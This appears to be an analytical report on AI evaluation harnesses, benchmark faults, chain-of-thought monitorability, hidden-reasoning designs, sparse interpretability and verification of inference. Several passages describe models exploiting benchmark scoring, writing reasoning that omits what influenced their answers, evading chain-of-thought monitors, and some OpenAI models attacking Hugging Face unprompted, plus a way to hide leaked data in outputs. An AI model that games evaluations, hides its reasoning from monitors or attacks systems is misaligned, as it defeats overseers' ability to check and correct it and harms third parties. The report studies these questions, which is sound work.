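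| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two harnesses differ in what they carry forward between requests. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning, and it uses compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can keep building on its earlier work. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

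OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game at each move from a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once that record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to about a sixth.

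ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because it believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is better for judging what a model could do for a user or an attacker, because it is closer to real conditions. A safety assessor who used only a generic harness could badly underestimate the model. However, ARC Prize can see less of how Astra reaches its higher score with the adapter, because it can read Astra's notes but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

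Comparing scores across the two harnesses is wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase.

### SWE-bench Verified

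SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests that it can't see. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed the review, under the name SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then made SWE-bench Verified a standard part of their model announcements.

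By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 of the problems, or 59.4 percent.

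Most of the faulty tests were too narrow. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests were too wide. One task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three even though only one was in the description.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4 percent fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems still make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved none of them and all the rest would score about 84 percent, only three points above the best result at the time.

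Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or task details that they should not have had access to. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description left out. It had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

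The tasks were public, so anyone could have found the narrow tests earlier. But a company announcing a new model wants a score that readers can compare with its rivals' scores. A score on a better test is of little use until other companies report theirs, and a company that leaves out the usual score may look as if it is hiding something. It was also reasonable to keep the benchmark for a while. When the best models solved 30 percent of the problems, it hardly mattered that another 16 percent were unfair, but the same faults mattered much more once models solved 80 percent.

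### The successor had the same faults

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other companies move to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of leaked answers. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it.

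If 200 of the 731 tasks were broken, 531 were sound. The best model's score of 80.3 percent means it passed about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those were broken. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check only part of what the description requires. Models may also have found answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The findings were reported to the benchmark project, which did not reply.

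Neither benchmark was strongly locked in, since one large company could persuade people to stop using it and the new tasks worked much like the old ones. But that similarity also brought the faults back, because both benchmarks take code changes from existing projects and grade models with tests that programmers wrote to check one particular repair. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, which should avoid the problem but will cost much more.

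### The cost of measuring longer tasks

METR writes many of its own tasks, but models keep becoming too capable for those tasks to measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, then averages the times of those who succeed.

Measuring how long people take gets expensive as tasks get longer. If three people attempt each task at $100 an hour, a one-hour task costs $300 and a 40-hour task costs $12,000. A hundred 40-hour tasks would cost $1.2 million, before counting people who give up. The version of the suite that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

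METR was already building longer tasks in November 2025 because the best models could do many of the existing ones, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The January version had about twice as many long tasks as the one before. But METR called that version "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and in May it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next large update came only in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tasks in that update as far longer and in some cases more open-ended.

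Because there are few very long tasks, a handful of results can change a strong model's time horizon a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61. METR also reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate, for instance because a model had exploited the scoring.

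Adding new tasks to a benchmark also changes the results for older models. When METR did this in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

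The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could put each time horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

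METR is also trying a measure that needs no human baseline. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. This measures how much better one model is than another as an assistant, but not what either could do alone.

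### When a safety threshold depends on a benchmark

OpenAI uses coding evaluations in its decisions about safety and deployment, including those under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties a model's safeguards to its dangerous capabilities. A model can look safer than it is if a test rejects correct answers, or more dangerous if the answers have leaked. The choice of harness alone could also determine the decision. If a company had promised extra protections for any model that scored 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would need them when tested with one harness but not with the other.

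Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how hard this is in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data.

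METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold of 2 falls within that interval, so this measurement can't show whether the company has crossed it. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. METR also had interviews and other internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted much of it from the public version, so outsiders have to rely heavily on the benchmark scores.

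### Stable standards and shared blind spots

There is a strong case for changing tests slowly. Researchers can't measure a trend if the test changes every few months, and a limit wouldn't constrain a company that could replace the test whenever a model came close to failing it. Users also help fix the tools they share. Hundreds of them have contributed to Inspect, whereas a benchmark that only one organisation runs may never get an outside audit.

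When everyone relies on the same benchmarks, everyone can miss the same thing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests a computer can grade favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the forecasts suggest. METR accepts part of this criticism, saying that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

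This blind spot makes models look more capable than they are, while a harness that discards their reasoning makes them look less capable. Evaluators therefore can't cover both errors with a safety margin in one direction.

Benchmarks also influence which models people build. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a loop much like Hooker's hardware lottery, in which designs that do well on popular benchmarks attract money and researchers, and so improve further. The paper points out that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which reason explicitly with probabilities, would do after the same investment as neural networks. That is true, but it is a weak argument for any particular alternative, just as not knowing how good a gas-cooled reactor would be by now is a weak argument for that design.

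Sharing a harness is probably less risky than sharing tasks. Evaluators can write their own tests in Inspect, and METR still tries out scaffolds on a small set of tasks before it evaluates a model. But evaluators who share a harness lose a second measurement to compare with the first. METR needed two harnesses to discover that GPT-4o and o3 did better in Vivaria, and it is now winding down Vivaria's development and advising new projects to use Inspect.

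A full time-horizon evaluation takes METR about 1,000 runs, so a partial check that repeats a tenth of the tasks in a different harness would add only about 100. UK AISI also analyses transcripts of what models did during a test, which can show that a model failed because a tool broke, or passed because it found the answer rather than solving the task. ARC Prize has decided to publish results from both of its harnesses, clearly labelled.

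## Effects on how far a model's reasoning can be inspected

Evaluators learn most from a test transcript when it includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Models may write out this reasoning partly because of the chips they run on. Accelerators are well suited to designs that process many tokens at once, and these designs can do only a limited amount of sequential reasoning before they have to write something down. But the same chips also make it very expensive to train and run models whose weights are mostly zero, which researchers find much easier to analyze internally.

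### From parallel chips to written reasoning

Transformers replaced older recurrent networks partly because they process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU busy. This also limits how many steps of computation can follow one another. Each layer needs the results of the layer below, so in a model with 60 layers, information passes through 60 layers before the output, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Attention can carry information to later tokens, and each layer passes it up to the next, but it can return to the first layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token as new input.

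Suppose this 60-layer model writes 500 tokens of reasoning. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chain can contain up to 60 × 500 = 30,000 layer steps in sequence. In general, a model with L layers has L sequential steps for a single token and roughly L × T over T written tokens. In one pass, the 60-layer model can't solve a problem that takes 5,000 layer steps in sequence, but it might solve it by writing at least 84 tokens.

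*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes precise the argument by Korbak and colleagues (2025) that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". It uses circuits, which in computer science are diagrams of simple operations that feed into one another. A circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path. If a computation has a circuit of depth 60, a machine with enough processors can finish it in about 60 rounds. Chips that favour computations with few rounds therefore also favour models that do little hidden reasoning in sequence.

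Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith that circuits can do the same work as an idealised kind of transformer without getting deeper as the text gets longer. This rules out some problems unless the model writes out intermediate steps, though not every problem that looks sequential. Adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds if the machine adds them in pairs, then adds the totals in pairs, and so on. Planning a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes seems harder. Most theorists believe no shallow circuit of reasonable size can do it in general, but nobody has proved this.

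Mamba is a useful test of the argument because it is a recurrent model that runs well on GPUs. In simplified form, each token changes the state h to ah + b. If one token uses a₁ and b₁ and the next uses a₂ and b₂, together they change h to a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form. A chip can therefore combine the changes in pairs and process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. Older recurrent networks apply a more complicated function to the state at every token, so their steps don't combine this way. Because Mamba's steps do combine, it runs fast on a GPU and its hidden sequence of steps is short.

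The link from hardware to readable reasoning is therefore plausible, and more than a historical coincidence. But transformers also succeeded because of their quality, and nobody knows whether recurrent models would have beaten them on a different kind of chip.

### Measuring the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next. Each operation may combine at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three steps. They look for the shallowest circuit of reasonable size because, without a size limit, a huge table of precomputed answers could do anything in very few steps.

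Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible in practice, but any circuit that performs the computation gives an upper limit on the depth required. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the limits range from 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text would add just 20 steps.

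The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that a company could apply before it trains a model. The model must first have learned to produce text, code or other material that people understand. Its output may not include new symbols or lists of numbers that had no meaning in that first stage of training. Nor may engineers rebuild the model so that it treats ordinary words as a code for something else. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

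depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each token's list of numbers, and S the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the numbers per token raises it only to 5,400, while doubling the layers raises it to 10,320.

The table applies this to four ways of using the same 60 layers. In a looped transformer, each token goes through the same layers several times before the model writes the next one. In latent reasoning, the model passes its activations back to the first layer instead of writing words.

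| Design | Longest hidden sequence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that writes 500 tokens of reasoning | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, 2 passes per token | 10,320 |
| Looped transformer, 10 passes per token | 51,600 |
| Latent reasoning, 500 steps | 2,580,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that writes out a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, and developers have mostly made models think longer by having them write more.

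Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their small networks for each token, probably have less depth for their size. An automatic calculator built by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a depth of 4,096 for a hypothetical model of this type with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for each token. It gave 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The hypothetical model had only 28 layers because most of its parameters were side by side instead of stacked. This is another design that became popular partly because it suits the hardware, and it too leaves less room for hidden sequences.

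Kimi K3, a large open Chinese model, is an exception. It uses Gated DeltaNet, a relative of Mamba whose updates are harder to combine, and has noticeably more depth per layer than ordinary transformers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition. The model contains a small calculation with many sequential steps that does very little work.

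### Weak points in the argument

A model's depth limits how many steps it can take in a row in a single pass, but not how much it can compute at each step. A large model does billions of multiplications per pass. Misbehaviour that takes little planning may need no written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss it.

Training can also teach a model to use its layers better. Sheffield and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which researchers trained a model to do several steps of its written reasoning within one pass. The model's depth stayed the same, but it wrote out less of its reasoning. A limit of 5,160 operations helps a monitor only if the model would need more than that to do something harmful in secret, and nobody knows how many it would need.

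Inspecting a model's reasoning also requires the words in its chain of thought to keep their ordinary meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this at first, because a model learns to write by imitating people. But later training rewards the model for right answers, and the more of this training a company does, the weaker the reason to expect readable text. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave ordinary meaning out of their measure. This makes the measure easy to apply in advance, but a chain of thought that has turned into gibberish still counts as readable.

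Even clear written reasoning may not give the real reason for a model's answer. A model might use a hint in the question and then write an argument that doesn't mention it. In the two 2025 studies that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite on this point, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor on tasks they could do only with written reasoning. This supports the central claim on hard tasks, where it should be strongest. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who trained a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually succeed.

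An imperfect record of a model's reasoning can still be very useful. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

### Models that reason in activations

In late 2024, researchers at Meta presented Coconut, a model that can feed its final activations back in as the next input instead of writing a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536. A model that passes on the whole list doesn't have to put its reasoning into words, but people can no longer read that reasoning.

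Chips make Coconut's design somewhat less attractive. If the training text already contains written reasoning, a transformer can process all of it at once, but Coconut has to compute each thought before starting the next, so a hundred thoughts take a hundred passes in a row. The disadvantage is smaller in later training, where models generate their own reasoning one token at a time anyway.

Looped transformers avoid most of the problem because all the tokens of a training text can go through the first loop together, then through the second, which keeps the chip busy. The loops also share one set of weights, which saves memory. Developers therefore have little hardware reason to avoid this kind of hidden reasoning, and may have a reason to adopt it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary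 ones while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

A small number of loops makes only a modest difference. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, and a 64-layer model would not cause alarm. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that reusing layers doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. It adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would. If a model can give an answer after any number of loops, engineers could record its provisional answer after each one, though that would tell them much less than written reasoning.

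Loops are easier to add than layers. Some designs let the operator change the number of loops after training, so a company could make its model do more reasoning that isn't written out as text, without building a new model. In one variant, the first loop for each token can use what the last loop computed for earlier tokens. Information can then return to the bottom of the model without becoming text, and the sequence of hidden computation grows with every token.

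Other designs also weaken the constraint. In abstract chain of thought, the model writes with an extra set of symbols that have no meaning to people. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in 2026, drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly, carrying numbers as well as words from one draft to the next. Its researchers argue that interpretability tools can often reveal what those numbers represent. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such tools can fully replace readable reasoning and expect them to work less well on larger models.

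### GPT-6 Astra

The most advanced models very probably use a limited form of hidden reasoning. In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth (also called looping) in part of its design. OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had restricted the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

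Astra still writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors, so Kahn's description of a looped transformer as having no readable output except its final answer doesn't fit it. No known frontier model reasons entirely in activations, as a scaled-up Coconut would. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had a depth of more than about 34,000, twice that of the deepest open model, whereas 500 steps of latent reasoning would give even a medium-sized model a depth in the millions.

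Pachocki's comparison does not rule out a real increase in depth. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate open models have been getting deeper, even a doubling would normally take years.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, mostly because Astra writes less. Astra could also do much more without writing any reasoning. In some cases it wrote a plausible argument that left out what had influenced its answer. However, a monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

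We would expect greater depth to lead to less writing and more hidden ability, but these changes don't prove that depth was the cause, because better training or a larger model could have the same effect. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design doesn't explain one of the changes, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover the shorter reasoning, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't published the design. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, though they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant role.

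The trend seems to have continued. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that a later version of Astra was again harder to monitor through its reasoning in some tests.

Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the example it set. If looping saves money, competitors have a reason to copy it and then to use more loops. Written reasoning also helps rivals train cheaper models by imitation, so a company may prefer to hide some of it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

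Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that three OpenAI safety researchers raised concerns about the readability of the company's models before it fired them around the start of October. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, which the researchers dispute.

Readable reasoning has some lock-in of its own. OpenAI has built monitoring systems that read Astra's chain of thought whenever the model uses tools. If a later model stopped writing its reasoning, the company would have to replace those systems, and its staff would lose a tool they use to find faults. OpenAI has said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are well behaved. But the lock-in is probably weak, because these losses are small compared with a large saving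 in computing, and part of them falls on the public rather than the company.

An agreement between companies could help keep models' reasoning open to inspection. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard that includes technical specifications as well as good intentions. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish the depth of their models, preferably as a multiple of a known model's depth so that they needn't reveal the whole design. Anyone who knows the design can calculate depth before training starts, so a company could also set a limit on depth while changing course is still cheap.

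Depth would have to be one measure among several, because a limit on it would stop something like Coconut but not a model that learned to do more within the same number of steps. Pachocki himself expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on the design.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Chips have probably held back another way of making models understandable, building them with far fewer connections. Barez and colleagues list several such methods under "interpretability by design". Some force most of a model's features to be inactive at any moment, and others limit which tokens attention can use. OpenAI's researchers instead removed connections by setting weights to zero.

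In a dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every number in the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one idea over hundreds of places.

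To see whether this helped, the team made up 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of the model's parts and the connections between them) that could still do it well. They froze every part outside the circuit at its average value so that it could no longer respond to the text. Among models that predicted code equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models.

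One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which the model uses to write the matching mark.

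A second circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average makes the model write two, as it should when one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model choose wrongly. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake that nobody had yet seen is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram.

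However, Gao and colleagues picked the three tasks they studied by hand because the tasks looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Making a model sparser makes its circuits easier to understand but makes it worse at predicting code. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

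### How much of the cost comes from chips

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Gao and colleagues' figure that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

Most of the penalty for running a trained sparse model could in principle come from the chip, because matrix units gain nothing from scattered zeros. If a matrix has 10 million weights and only 10,000 are nonzero, the chip does 1,000 times as many multiplications as it needs to. An ideal chip that skipped every zero without overhead could remove nearly the whole penalty for the sparsest models, but current GPUs can't come close to that.

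Even an ideal chip that skips zeros would remove only part of the extra computation needed to train a sparse model. Each layer needs three matrix products in training, and the chip could skip the zeros in two of them, the one that runs the layer and the one that passes the error signal back. The third calculates the changes to the weights, and it stays as large as before because Gao and colleagues calculate a change for every weight, including those currently at zero. If a sparse model took 300 times as much computation to train as a dense one, it would still take about 100 times as much on this chip. Zeros among the activations might save somewhat more, though the dense matrices at the start of training would reduce the saving.

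By this rough calculation, better chips alone would cut the cost of training by a factor of about three. Most of the rest comes from the training method. But the two causes are hard to separate completely, because researchers developed the method on chips where zeros save nothing, so they had little reason to look for one that skips them. With different chips, they might have found a cheaper method by now.

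That makes the harm from hardware easier to measure here than its benefit to readable reasoning, but the harm isn't necessarily larger. Written reasoning came with the most capable models at no extra cost. Researchers have so far used weight-sparse models to explain only simple behaviour in small models. Chips have therefore made a promising line of research more expensive, but nobody has shown that they kept a safer competitor off the market.

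### Finding sparse circuits in dense models

A sparse model might still help researchers understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model and linked them to it with what they call bridges. Before each attention step and each small network, one half of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back. Each bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are also working parts of the sparse model.

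The training also uses mixed runs, which begin in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other. These have to predict nearly the same next token as the original dense model. If the predictions match well, a researcher can study a circuit in the sparse model and then test whether the dense model works the same way. The results are preliminary. A sparse model that copied everything a frontier model does would presumably need hundreds of times as much computing power as that model, so bridges look more practical for a narrow range of behaviour.

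Yan and colleagues avoid training a second model. They take a weight matrix W from a finished model and look for two mostly empty matrices, A and B, whose product is close to it:

W ≈ AB

To find A and B, Yan and colleagues run a small amount of text through the model and keep the product AB accurate for the activations that occur, since errors elsewhere matter less. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with five inputs and four outputs has nine connections but contributes to 20 entries of W. Researchers can switch units off one at a time to see which ones a task depends on.

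Compared with transcoders and other trained replacements that changed the model's predictions equally little, the method used less than 1 percent as much data, and its circuits generally needed fewer connections to do the same tasks. The tests included models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, far more than any weight-sparse model so far.

In that largest model, however, they replaced only one matrix. They replaced all 48 attention and small-network matrices together only in GPT-2 small, and had to retrain the remaining weights because the small errors added up. The tasks were also simple, such as choosing the right pronoun or working out which person in a sentence received something. A circuit with fewer connections should be easier to understand, but the comparisons counted connections and, unlike Gao and colleagues' work with the brackets, didn't test whether people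 could use the circuits to predict a model's mistakes.

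## Verifying computation and adding safeguards to installed chips

Inspecting a model helps outsiders only if the company runs that model for its users. An auditor could check this by repeating a recorded request on the approved model and comparing the answers. But the answers often differ even if the company used that model, because of how chips round numbers.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

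The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total, because the chip stores each number with a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up thousands of products to get a single activation, so the order still affects the result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

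A trained language model can give different outputs for the same input. The varying order in which a GPU's many threads finish is mostly not the cause, although engineers often blame it. Horace He's team repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and got results identical to the last digit.

The number of requests the serving engine handles together varies. When there are many, a kernel can give each of the GPU's cores whole sums to compute. When there are few, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial totals. The same numbers are therefore added in a different order, which affects rounding. Users can't control how busy a server is, so the rounding in their requests varies slightly from one minute to the next. This also happens on ordinary processors and TPUs.

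The difference is usually too small to see. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

Horace He's team gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the model to always pick the most likely token, which should have removed all randomness. It still produced 80 different answers, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

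The team then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, for example, an ordinary kernel might split them into four pieces of 250 one time and a different number of pieces the next, depending on how many cores are free. The new kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

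The fix made the engine slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the new kernels. After the team improved the attention kernel, the requests took 42 seconds, still 62 percent longer than on ordinary vLLM. The team had spent little time on speed, and a production version would probably do better. The guarantee covers only one type of GPU and one version of the software.

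### Checking a claimed computation

In the Feynman experiment, the most common text appeared 78 times in 1,000. An honest company's repeat run would therefore match its first answer at most 7.8 percent of the time. An auditor who required an exact match would wrongly suspect the company at least 92 percent of the time.

Fixed-order kernels would solve this if the company accepted the loss of speed and the auditor had the same chips and software. Auditing is easier in a market with one dominant chip, because an auditor could buy that chip and repeat almost anyone's work. To audit Anthropic, which runs its models on several kinds of chip, the auditor might need some of each.

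Newer methods allow small differences instead. The auditor feeds the model the company's recorded answer, rather than asking for a fresh one, and looks at how the model scores each token. In the Feynman case, "Queens" and "New" have almost the same score, so she would accept either, but "Boston" would score far lower and fail. Because she already has the whole text, one pass through the model can check all 1,000 tokens, and an early difference can't change the tokens that follow.

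When a company's model picks tokens partly at random, the auditor also needs the random numbers it used. Token-DiFR, a method that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, has the company and the auditor use the same random numbers, which leaves very few tokens that an honest company could have picked. In their tests, about 300 tokens were enough to reveal that a company had reduced the precision of the model's weights to four bits. Another method, TOPLOC, compares short fingerprints of the model's activations and tolerates the small differences between types of GPU.

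Any tolerance lets a dishonest operator hide some information in a model's answers. If one token in ten has two acceptable choices, the operator could hide 100 bits in an answer of 1,000 tokens. Leaking the 16 GB of weights of an 8-billion-parameter model this way would take about 1.3 billion answers, but leaking a password would be quick.

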